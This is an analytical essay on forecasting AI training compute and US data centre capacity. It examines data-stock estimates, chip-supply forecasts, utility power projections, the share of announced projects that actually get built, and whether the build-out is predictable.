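In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues compared the stock of public human text with the amount that developers train on. In their 2024 revision, they estimated that the web pages indexed by search engines contain 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They lowered this figure because only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to use, then raised it because developers can train on the good text several times, which is worth three to five times as much data as a single pass. The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

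For demand, the researchers gave equal weight to two projections. One extends the past growth of training datasets, 2.4× a year, while the other derives dataset size from projected compute and slows after about 2030. In the median case, the largest dataset matches the stock in size in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Developers often train a model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. If frontier developers did this, the date would be about a year earlier.

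The dates look surprisingly precise, given that the ends of the stock estimate differ by a factor of 16. Demand growing at 2.4× a year increases 16-fold in just over three years, so a large error in the stock moves the date only slightly. Adding private messages and closed platforms could bring the raw stock to 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the date by only about a year and a half. The same uncertainty looks much larger in FLOP, where 16-fold becomes roughly 250-fold because compute rises with the square of the data.

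The earliest of those dates, 2026, has arrived. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run the size of Grok 4's would use about 40 trillion tokens, a tenth of the effective stock. If training compute grew 5× a year from there, the stock would run out in 2028, so the original median still looks reasonable on its own assumptions.

Those assumptions matter less now, because developers can add compute without adding human text at the same rate. In reinforcement learning, a model generates much of its own training material by attempting problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that human text might become scarce before 2030, but that synthetic data (text generated by models), images and video should allow training runs to keep growing.

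The evidence for synthetic data is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Elsewhere it is more mixed, and models trained repeatedly on model output can become more uniform and less realistic. In a speculative calculation from 2024, Epoch AI estimated that generating good enough data would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. If compute grows 5× a year, that doubling is a delay of about five months. Forecasters should therefore treat scarce text as a need for more compute if synthetic data works widely, but if it works only where answers are easy to check, the 2028 date still constrains the rest of training.

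### Building up from chip production

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, started from chip factories and worked forwards. The forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. It has four steps:

1. Packaging and memory capacity doubles each year, but harder manufacturing takes back a factor of 1.2, so chip production grows about 1.65× a year.
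2. Chips of a given size improve 1.35× a year. Together with production, this makes the world's AI compute grow about 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.
3. The leading company's share of that compute rises from about 5% to between 15% and 20%, so its own compute grows 3.4× a year.
4. The company divides its compute between uses. Training runs fall from 40% of the total to 20% as research experiments take more.

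The result is a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP that ends in March 2027. An error at any step carries through to this number. Dean gives no intervals, only a verbal label for each section. The production and distribution sections are "uncertain but informed", while the section on how the company uses its compute is "a best guess not an informed forecast".

The labels show which parts to trust more, but not how far off they might be. Replacing the 1.65× growth in production with the 30% to 100% a year from Epoch AI's 2024 study would give a rough range of about 47 million to 150 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027.

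The labels also don't separate forecasts from consequences of the scenario's assumptions. Dean labels the sections on chip production and automated AI research "uncertain but informed", but according to the introduction, the research section depends heavily on the rapid progress that the scenario assumes. A reader could accept the chip forecast and reject the scenario, or the reverse.

The chip forecast is easier to check. Dean projected a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million soon afterwards.

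### Checking power forecasts against chip supply

Forecasters can also use chip production to test other people's forecasts. If utilities expect more data centres than the world's chips could fill, some will stay unbuilt or empty. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) applied this test to US power forecasts. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, commissioned the work.

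The consultants added up forecasts from grid operators and utilities that cover 77% of the US power sector, using the low case where there was one. Data centre demand in these forecasts grows by 57 GW between 2025 and 2030. The consultants estimated that each AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs about 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 watts in 2030. The forecasts therefore imply about 5.8 million new chips a year in the United States alone.

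To estimate supply, London Economics International started with the 3.85 million data centre chips sold worldwide in 2023 and assumed average growth of 10.7% a year. That supply would be enough for 63 GW of new data centres worldwide by 2030, so meeting the US forecasts would take 90% of the world's new AI chips. The United States currently buys slightly less than half, and the firm concluded that the forecasts were not credible.

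The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. The consultants took it from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry and considered it generous. But AI chips were a small and fast-growing part of that industry, and Epoch AI had already projected that they would grow 30% to 100% a year. If growth were 30% a year from 2025 and the consultants' other figures stayed the same, the world's new AI chips would use about 108 GW. The US forecasts would then require 53% of those chips, which is close to the country's existing share. At that growth rate, the test gives no reason to reject the forecasts, although they may still be too high for other reasons, such as developers asking several utilities to serve the same project.

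Others have repeated the 90% figure without its qualifications. The World Resources Institute describes it as 90% of global semiconductor output, which would include the chips in phones and cars.

### Two models, 42 GW apart

A year later, a similar comparison gave the opposite result. BloombergNEF published two estimates of US data centre capacity in July 2026. For the base case, its analysts track the individual projects that developers have announced and estimate how much will open and when, given the limits on energy supply. This gives 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035.

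The second model starts from a forecast of AI chip sales and calculates how much data centre capacity the chips would need. It gives 325 GW of new capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States. The chip model's forecast is 42 GW above the base case in 2030 and 63 GW above it in 2033. London Economics International had found too few chips to fill the planned data centres, whereas BloombergNEF found a shortage of data centres for the expected chips.

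The two estimates cannot both come true, because chips need data centres to run in. BloombergNEF says the gap could close if companies retire old chips sooner, install more chips abroad or buy fewer than expected, or if developers build data centres and power plants at unprecedented speed. In the chip model, 64% of new capacity goes to the United States. If that share were 50%, the US figure for 2033 would fall by about 45 GW, which would close most of the 63 GW gap. But the true shortfall is larger than 63 GW, because the chip model covers only AI servers while the base case covers all data centres.

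The gap is a measure of model uncertainty, which a range inside the project model would miss even if it covered delays and cancellations. If a forecaster gives each model a weight, the total uncertainty has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within the models} + \text{variance between their central estimates}$$

Suppose each model has a standard deviation of 10 GW for 2030, so its 80% range extends about 13 GW either way. The chip model gets a weight of only 20% because it is meant as an upper bound. The variance within the models is 100, and the variance between them is 0.2 × 0.8 × 42², or 282. Disagreement between the models accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total variance. A forecaster who published only the base model's range, 105 to 131 GW, would omit most of the uncertainty.

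Even the 42 GW may understate the disagreement. According to Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026), BloombergNEF found a spread of more than 100 GW between the lowest and highest of various organisations' forecasts. S&P, for example, expects demand above 180 GW in 2030. Some of that spread probably exists because the forecasters count different things.

Forecasts made with a single method can also change a lot between editions. BloombergNEF's base case for 2030 rose by 52%, or about 40 GW, in the seven months after December 2025, mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects. That increase is almost as large as the gap between the firm's two models. The firm's 2035 forecast rose even more, from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW in December and 194 GW the following July, according to James (2026) in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*.

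Even a forecast with low and high cases can need a large revision. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) uses data on operating, unfinished and announced data centres to build low, medium and high scenarios, in which data centres consume 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030. The projected range of demand is 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios, so a planner who had treated the earlier high case as a ceiling would have had to raise it.

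## How much of the announced data centre capacity gets built?

Developers build only part of the capacity they announce, and much of what they build opens late. Forecasts that start from lists of projects, such as BloombergNEF's base case, therefore depend on the realisation rate, the share of announced or requested capacity that developers build and use. Several recent estimates put this rate at about half, but they measure different things, and none accounts for data centres missing from the lists.

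### Why requests and announcements overstate what will come

Requesting power is much cheaper than building a data centre, so developers often do it before they have customers or financing. *Some consumers are paying to power data centers that don't exist yet* (Levy, 2025) reports that some also approach several utilities about the same project and, for competitive reasons, don't tell each utility about the others. If a developer asks three utilities for 1 GW each and builds one data centre, the realisation rate is 33%, even though the project succeeded. Texas now makes developers disclose duplicate requests, but only those within the state.

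Because developers also request larger connections than they need at first, a finished data centre can draw much less power than its developer requested.

Opening dates are often optimistic too. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, write that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, yet new developers sometimes promise one within a year. In their example, the builder of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius planned to finish 100 MW by the end of 2025, but only about 25 MW was running by mid-December. The first 50 MW building was planned to take four months and took 10 or 11, which is still very fast for the industry.

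Georgia Power's project list shows how large early-stage requests can be. *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, a review by the American clean-energy nonprofit RMI, puts the utility's potential new demand from large customers, as of May 2026, at more than 68 GW by 2032, about four times its record peak. More than 60 GW of this was still in technical review, with no binding contract or financial commitment. To serve the full 68 GW, Georgia Power would have to connect over 11 GW a year, compared with the roughly 0.1 GW of such projects it served a year before 2021.

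Developers had asked the utility AEP Ohio for 30 GW, nearly three times its typical peak demand. In 2025, Ohio's regulator made such requests more expensive by approving a tariff, a set of prices and terms, for data centres. It requires developers to prove they can pay, cover non-refundable study fees and accept exit fees if they break their contracts. Under the tariff, developers signed new contracts for only 5.6 GW, on top of the 12.2 GW already under contract.

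The 5.6 GW is 19% of the 30 GW, but the realisation rate may be different. Some developers may have moved to places with easier terms, and some that signed may build late or use less power than they contracted for. AEP Ohio's forecast demand for 2030 fell by only about a third, to 7.6 GW, which suggests that its forecasters had already discounted many of the requests.

### How ERCOT discounts requests

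ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has published its discounts and the data behind them. It needed the discounts because a 2023 state law told regulators to consider expected demand even when the customer had not signed a connection agreement. ERCOT now has to accept a letter in which an officer of the local utility vouches for the load. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) shows that the utilities' forecast of data centre growth by 2030 rose from 30 GW in 2024 to 78 GW a year later, mostly because of these letters.

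ERCOT compared earlier requests with what had happened, then made three adjustments:

1. It delays every new large load by 180 days. Loads due between 2022 and 2024 had arrived about 220 days late on average.
2. It reduces new data centre load to 49.8% of the request, because data centres due in those years had reached 49.8% of the load they requested.
3. It reduces load supported only by an officer's letter to 55.4%. Of the load of this kind due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025.

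ERCOT applies the cuts one after another (Lamb and Morris, *Long-term Load Forecast for 2025*, 2025). It counts 49.8% of a data centre's request if the developer has a contract, and 0.498 × 0.554, or about 28%, if the developer has only a letter. If a developer with only a letter requests 1 GW for January 2030, ERCOT counts 276 MW from July.

ERCOT then adds the adjusted loads to a base forecast of ordinary demand, which covers economic growth, electric vehicles, existing cryptocurrency sites and rooftop solar. According to Ascend Analytics' *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth*, the adjustments lower the total for 2030 from 208 GW to 138 GW. RMI calculates that 37% of the requested load remains after the adjustments. This is consistent with Ascend's totals if developers had requested about 111 GW and ordinary demand makes up the other 97 GW of the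 original total. The 37% is lower than the 49.8% because so much of the requested load was backed by letters.

The 55.4% figure probably counts some delays twice. A project due in December 2024 that opened 220 days late would start in July 2025, so it would look like a failure in ERCOT's February count. ERCOT then delays the remaining load by another 180 days. This adjustment lowers a 2030 forecast too much.

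It could also be too lenient. The data come from projects due by 2024, most of which developers planned before the present rush, and a request for 2030 has more time to go wrong. ERCOT gives no range around any of the three numbers. Despite its apparent precision, a figure such as 49.8% describes one group of past projects and may not hold for the next.

ERCOT discounts large loads more heavily when it forecasts income from the fee that funds it. It assumes a 365-day delay and counts only 20% of the energy from loads with letters. After the data centre cut, that leaves about 10% of a request, compared with 28% in the planning forecast. ERCOT reasonably wanted a cautious estimate for its budget, but neither percentage is a neutral estimate of what will happen.

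For transmission planning, the regulator also let planners count all contracted load in full and drop the 180-day delay, while keeping the percentage cuts for letters. This produced a forecast of 150 to 156 GW for 2031, according to ERCOT (2025).

### Replacing the discount with a test of commitment

In 2026, ERCOT's preliminary load forecast reached 278 GW for 2029 and 368 GW for 2032. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the regulator two ways to lower it. The first was to apply an updated realisation rate, based on large computing loads that were due to start by March 2026. The second was to count only projects that qualified for Batch Zero, a new process in which ERCOT studies large connection requests together instead of one at a time.

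The regulator chose Batch Zero in June. Under it, projects that have completed their studies count as base load, less advanced ones go into the joint study, and the least advanced wait for a later batch. Commissioners said this would base planning on actual numbers (ERCOT, 2026). In July, ERCOT's chief executive told state senators to expect a peak of about 175 GW in 2032 (Cobler, 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*). That is less than half the April forecast for that year.

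A commitment test is itself an uncertain guide to what will be built. In June, ERCOT expected just over 100 GW to qualify for either of the first two groups. By the end of July, its preliminary count of eligible load was about 205 GW (ERCOT 2026). Developers have a strong reason to meet the standard for entering the study, so a test that separates serious projects from speculative ones in its first year may work less well later.

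The test also doesn't show how much power a project will draw. By May 2026, large loads totalling 9,062 MW had passed the last step before connection and had ERCOT's permission to start using the grid. ERCOT (2026) calculated that the sites' individual peaks that month added up to 4,145 MW, or 46% of the approved load.

RMI reports that PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, requires projects due within three years to show a firm commitment, such as a service agreement or a construction contract. Later projects must show progress, such as control of a site, or PJM discounts them. This makes sense because a serious project due next year should already have contracts, but one due in 2032 may not have them yet.

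Other forecasters assign a probability to each stage of development. Chernyakhovskiy's method for the US government's National Laboratory of the Rockies assumes that 95% of data centres under construction and 50% of planned ones will open (*Load Forecasting for a Structurally Uncertain Grid*, 2026). It then varies how heavily operators use them, from 40% to 90% of capacity, and how much power goes to cooling. Unlike ERCOT's fixed percentages, this produces a range. But the 50% is an assumption, and "planned" covers projects with very different prospects. Applied to the 60 GW in technical review at Georgia Power, it would give 30 GW, which is hard to believe.

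### Checking projects one by one

In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg, Lamb and Morris tried to improve on ERCOT's percentages by investigating individual sites. Rosenberg and Goldberg work for the consultancy DNV, and Lamb and Morris had presented ERCOT's 2025 forecast.

The forecast is based on a sample of 41 Texas sites from a commercial database of data centres and 40 requests from the utilities' log. Each was checked against permits, satellite images, local news and other records to judge whether and when it would open, and the results were then scaled up. The low and high cases differ from the base case mainly in the opening dates.

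| Installed capacity in the ERCOT region (GW) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13.7 | 19.4 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Base | 14.7 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 44.8 |
| High | 30.7 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |

The range is 20 GW wide for 2027 but 1 GW wide for 2030, although uncertainty normally grows with the forecast horizon. The range narrows because the researchers followed a fixed list of projects, nearly all of which have opened or failed by 2030 in every case. The 2030 range leaves out projects that developers had yet to propose. It also leaves out most of the uncertainty about how many listed projects will fail, since the three cases end up with almost the same total. Rosenberg and colleagues use a separate model for later years, with a base case of 42 GW in 2030 and 48 GW in 2035.

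The base case also has Texas adding 21 GW in 2027. The whole United States added 13 GW in the year to July 2025, by the researchers' own figures. Each project may look feasible on its own, but they will all need electricians, transformers and grid connections at the same time.

The paper's evidence on power use is stronger, because it comes from meter readings at 54 Texas data centres. Among sites with at least four and a half years of data, peak demand averaged 40% to 50% of the approved connection after two years. This supports ERCOT's cut of about half and suggests that low use by finished sites explains much of it. However, only six of the 54 were large AI data centres, and the sites with such long records opened before the AI build-out. Companies that have paid for scarce AI chips may run them harder, which would raise power use.

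The base and high cases, converted to peak load, stay close to ERCOT's 2025 forecast until 2027, then grow more slowly than the forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the difference partly to ERCOT's starting list, which included many large projects due between 2027 and 2032 that nobody could identify well enough to check. ERCOT had also applied a discount based on older projects to these.

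### The dispute over 2026

In early 2026, the data firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the data centre capacity due that year might not open by December. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Sightline expected about 12 GW in the United States, of which only 5 GW was under construction. After Bloomberg used the figures in April, other outlets left out "up to" and reported that half of the year's data centres faced delay or cancellation. Some described late projects as cancelled.

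In July, Patrizio (2026) reported similar figures in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. They came from the energy intelligence firm Currence, which described the same 777 projects and 190 GW as Sightline. Currence counted 16 GW due in 2026, of which 5 GW was under construction, and expected 30% to 50% to be late. Those numbers are hard to reconcile, because Currence says construction takes 12 to 18 months, so almost 70% would be late if the other 11 GW had not started. The 30% to 50% estimate makes more sense if some of those projects were further along than the data showed.

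Satellite images provided more direct evidence of delays. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a Financial Times report based on work by SynMax, a company that tracks construction from space. In Shackelford County, Texas, Oracle was due to receive a 1.4 GW campus of ten buildings for OpenAI in the second half of 2026. In early April, the images showed six cleared plots and signs of building on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle both said the work was on schedule.

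Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis replied that Sightline had used the wrong denominator. In their view, its list consists mainly of large public announcements, many by inexperienced developers, and misses much of what established companies are building. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis had never expected the speculative projects to come online in 2026, so their delays did not change its forecast. Over six months, its estimate of capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for the big cloud companies' own data centres and by less than 5% for leased sites.

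A stable forecast can still be inaccurate. SemiAnalysis cites as a success its prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. But in June, with half the year left, the prediction matched only CoreWeave's own guidance, not a final result. SemiAnalysis also does not publish a full list of its hits and misses. Still, its objection to using announced projects as the denominator is sound, because half of them can be late in a year when the industry builds nearly as much as good forecasters expected.

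Sightline, SynMax and SemiAnalysis all sell data on the industry, so each has a commercial reason to argue that public information is unreliable and its own is better. A full count for 2026 will not be possible until the year is over. The best evidence so far is a test SynMax ran on its own forecasts.

### The capacity that was not on the list

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* revisits a list from 8 September 2025. The 168 projects on it, totalling 11 GW, were due to open by 30 June 2026, but only 5.5 GW opened on time.

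Yet about 10 GW came online in all, because projects added to the database after September contributed another 5.3 GW. (The two parts add up to 10.8 GW, so the total is approximate.) A forecaster who believed every date on the list would have predicted 11 GW and been nearly right, because the capacity that was late almost equalled the capacity missing from the list. Correctly expecting half of the listed capacity to be late, but making no allowance for unlisted projects, would have produced a forecast of 5.5 GW and missed almost half of what opened.

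A forecast built from a list therefore needs two terms:

$$\text{capacity opened} = \text{listed capacity} \times \text{realisation rate} + \text{capacity not on the list}$$

In this test, unlisted capacity mattered as much as the realisation rate, which is the focus of most debate about announcements. Large data centres usually take more than nine months to build, so developers had probably started many of the missing projects before September. That supports SemiAnalysis's complaint that lists of announcements are incomplete. Over longer periods, newly proposed projects should make the unlisted capacity larger still. The test covers only one list and one nine-month period, so it gives no good reason to expect the two errors to cancel again.

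SynMax also tested its own predictions. It gives each project an earliest, a median and a latest completion date, based on how long similar construction has taken. Developers had promised to finish 12 projects before SynMax's earliest date, and 11 of those projects were late. The sample is small, but this is good evidence that satellite images can identify unrealistic schedules.

The results at the median date are less clear. SynMax writes that accuracy there was "near 50%", as probability theory would predict, but its table gives 66% of projects and 69% of capacity. The table covers only projects whose promised date was earlier than SynMax's median, and shows how many were late. If the medians were well calibrated, more than half of these projects should be late, because SynMax gave each one less than an even chance of finishing by its promised date. So 69% is plausible, but it doesn't test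 the median. To test it, SynMax would have to report how many projects finished by their median date, which should be about half.

SynMax concludes that watching construction predicts opening dates better than any other method on the market. The test compared SynMax's dates only with the reported ones, so it doesn't show how SynMax would do against a forecaster such as SemiAnalysis.

### Several different halves

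The estimates so far are close enough that they seem to confirm each other, but they answer different questions.

| Rate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Listed US capacity that opened on time, September 2025 to June 2026 | SynMax |
| 55.4% | Texas load with officers' letters, due in 2024, in service by February 2025 | Vegas and colleagues |
| 49.8% | Load of Texas data centres due 2022 to 2024, as a share of requests | Vegas and colleagues |
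| 46% | Peak use by approved large loads in Texas, May 2026 | ERCOT |
| 40% to 50% | Peak use by Texas data centres after two years, as a share of their connection | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| 50% | Assumed chance that a planned data centre will open | Chernyakhovskiy |

A late project may still open next year, whereas a finished site that uses half of its connection may never need the rest. A chipmaker wants to know how many buildings will be ready, but a grid planner also needs to know how much power they will draw. If half of the planned sites open and each draws 45% of its connection at peak, the planner should expect about 23% of the requested load. Multiplying ERCOT's 49.8% by the 46% would count low use by finished sites twice, because both figures already reflect it.

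### When projects succeed or fail together

Even a correct realisation rate gives only an average. The range around it depends on whether projects tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a region has 20 planned data centres of 0.5 GW, and each has a 50% chance of opening by a certain date. The expected total is 5 GW. For $N$ projects of size $s$, each with probability $p$ of opening and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the variance is

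$$N s^2 p(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

If the projects are independent, the variance is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.1 GW. If the correlation is 0.3, the term in square brackets rises from 1 to 6.7, the standard deviation rises to 2.9 GW, and a rough 80% range widens from 3.6–6.4 GW to 1.3–8.7 GW.

Having more projects barely reduces the uncertainty when their outcomes are correlated. If the region had 200 data centres of 0.05 GW, the standard deviation would fall to 0.35 GW with independent projects, but only to 2.8 GW with a correlation of 0.3. A forecaster who simulates hundreds of independent projects will therefore get a very narrow range, mostly because they assumed independence.

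Uncertainty about the realisation rate has the same effect as correlation between projects, because if the true rate might be well above or below 50%, every project's chances rise or fall together. In this example, a correlation of 0.3 is equivalent to a large standard deviation in the rate, 27 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation would be 0.04 and the total would have a standard deviation of 1.5 GW, still a third more than if the projects were independent.

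One decision can affect many projects. In August 2026, the Texas governor's audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid halted approvals across the state (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centre load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). By September, ERCOT was preparing to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). A forecaster who had treated those projects as independent would have thought simultaneous delays on that scale practically impossible.

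The strength of the correlation depends on the date being forecast. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reports that Texas had resumed reviewing environmental permits for data centres by mid-November. A pause of a few months can push many openings from 2027 into 2028 but have little effect on the total for 2032. Such a pause also matters less for a national forecast than for a Texan one, unless other states follow.

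Some projects are negatively correlated, which narrows the range for total capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that when a buyer drops out of the queue for electrical equipment, the manufacturer gives its place to the next buyer, so one project's failure can speed up another. Duplicate requests are the extreme case. If a developer requests power for the same 0.5 GW project from two utilities and is certain to build it with one of them, each utility may have a 50% chance of serving it, but the national total will be 0.5 GW either way.

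## Is the build-out predictable, or does it depend on choices still to be made?

Some forecasters extrapolate the build-out as a regular process, while others see it as a long series of decisions by investors, lenders, regulators and customers, any of whom could refuse. The Texas audit showed how one decision can delay a large amount of capacity, yet worldwide compute has grown at a fairly steady rate through many such decisions. Past forecast errors are a fair guide to future ones if the process is regular, but if it depends on decisions, forecasters also have to allow for refusals that have no precedent in the data.

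### The case for predictability

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, make a moderate version of this case in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). They reviewed methods for predicting when AI will match people at most economically valuable work, and concluded that some inputs carry "genuine predictive signal". Compute trends follow from the economics of hardware, and investment reflects informed bets by companies that lose money if they are wrong. They rated the robustness of both signals as high, and that of predictions of specific dates as low.

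The ratings are limited evidence that the build-out is predictable, because Sarma and colleagues treated compute as a clue to future AI capabilities and did not test whether anyone can forecast compute itself. The ratings also measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts dates. Investment's independence is doubtful, because the companies that spend the most often make the boldest predictions about AI. Some may also spend mainly because they fear falling behind a competitor.

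The record of spending is better evidence. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies' capex had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, in line with an earlier Epoch AI projection. Demand for tokens also appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Companies also announce much of their spending in advance. *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026) reported that by February 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had committed to capex of $660 billion to $690 billion for the year, nearly double the 2025 level.

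Most of the growth in AI computing power comes from higher spending, and that part will continue only if people spend more each year than they did the year before. On a logarithmic scale, better value for money accounts for about a quarter of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, and a little over 40% of the growth in computing power from all newly sold AI chips.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) estimated how fast AI training compute would grow if spending stopped rising. He estimated that the compute of the largest training systems was growing 3.55× a year and their cost 2.35× a year. At that pace, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought unlikely unless AI had become much more capable by then. With flat spending, compute would grow only 1.4× a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase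 he expected between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years.

A commenter put the slower rate at about 1.56× a year, partly because weaker investment would squeeze chipmakers' profit margins and make chips cheaper. Nesov replied that margins can collapse only once, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. That difference matters a lot in a five-year forecast, though hardly at all over a century.

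### The argument from lead times

Spending could slow well before the money runs out. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho gave this argument:

1. Nobody knows how much a far larger build-out would earn. xAI spent nearly $10 billion on hardware for one phase of its Colossus data centre, and a thousandfold increase would probably cost at least a thousand times as much.
2. Investors therefore prefer to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold each time, and look at the returns before they pay for the next stage.
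3. Each stage takes longer than the last, because it requires larger and slower construction projects.
4. Investors wait longer for evidence of returns, so growth slows.

The third step rests on estimates of lead time, the period between planning an AI model and deploying it:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Close to zero |
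| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

This works out at about one extra year of lead time for each tenfold increase, the figure behind Epoch AI's estimate of a five-year delay to a trillion-dollar cluster. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so waiting once for the longer lead time would add only about two years. The delay reaches five years because the waits accumulate over successive rounds of investment. If companies start planning the next data centre while still building the last one, the waits overlap and the delay shrinks.

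Edelman and Ho noted reasons for doubt: xAI built Colossus in 122 days, developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and better tests of a model's economic value could let investors decide sooner. They also wrote that lead times might grow by four months per tenfold increase instead of eight, although their main estimate was about a year. Their case that lead times grow with scale is more convincing than their estimates of how much.

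Growth has sped up since then. The article's starting rate of 2.2× a year came from OpenAI's spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending was growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. Many of the investors who lent for Anthropic's build-out also did so before seeing returns.

This counts against the article's prediction that scaling would slow "soon", but it only weakly tests the mechanism. Developers had planned much of the capacity that opened in 2025 and 2026 before the article appeared. Higher chip rents inflated the spending figures, and the two companies grew partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute, which cannot continue for long. Epoch AI thinks total production could then accelerate enough to sustain their growth only with dramatic economic changes.

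### Forecasts that affect the outcome

A forecast of growth can help produce that growth. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity, and their example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry turned it into a shared plan, and Gordon Moore came to call it more or less self-fulfilling, because companies knew they would fall behind if they progressed more slowly than it predicted.

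Forecasts affect the AI build-out mainly through finance. Lenders rely on forecasts of a company's revenue, and their loans pay for the data centres that earn that revenue. If forecasters predict a bust, lenders may charge more, some projects will fail, and developers will have less compute to sell.

A simple model shows what this does to forecasting. Suppose a published forecast influences the outcome like this:

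$$\text{outcome} = a + b \times \text{forecast}$$

Suppose a published forecast influences the build-out, so that the outcome is 70 GW plus 0.3 times the forecast (both numbers are invented). A forecast of 100 GW then comes true exactly. A forecast of 120 GW leads to an outcome of 106 GW, and a forecast of 80 GW leads to 94 GW. Both forecasts are 20 GW away from the self-consistent one but miss the outcome by only 14 GW, so this kind of influence makes forecasters look more accurate than they are. The influence can also be negative, for example if a forecast of enormous power demand leads a state to restrict data centres, and then the errors look larger.

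A forecaster can still be neutral in the sense of looking for a self-consistent number, one that would remain accurate after people act on it, and ignoring which number would be useful to publish. But there may be two such numbers, because cheap loans and fast growth could sustain each other, and so could expensive loans and slow growth. An average of the two might be less likely than either.

The influence of forecasts on investment is hard to measure because forecasters and investors react to the same news. It also has physical limits, since even optimistic investors can't buy more chips than factories can make.

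Many of the projections come from companies that benefit when others believe them. According to *Don't Look Up* in Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, the roughly $1 trillion of chips that Nvidia's chief executive expects to sell would need $360 billion to $435 billion a year in compute spending. Apart from the largest cloud companies and Meta, only OpenAI and Anthropic were spending more than $500 million a year.

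Nvidia also helps finance its customers. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia had signed preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. The site warned that "independent capital is not independent demand". Sales are weaker evidence that end users want a product when the supplier arranges the financing.

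Research firms influence the build-out less directly. Clients for SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator Industry Model* include large cloud companies, chipmakers and investors, who use the model when making the decisions it predicts.

Company projections are still useful, especially for the next year or so, because a supplier knows its order book better than any outsider does. Further ahead, its projection is closer to a sales target. A forecaster should also avoid counting the same optimism several times, as happens when a developer's plan, its supplier's sales projection and an analyst's model are all based on the same future data centres.

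### Autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, several groups whose agreement the build-out needs became more hesitant at about the same time. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

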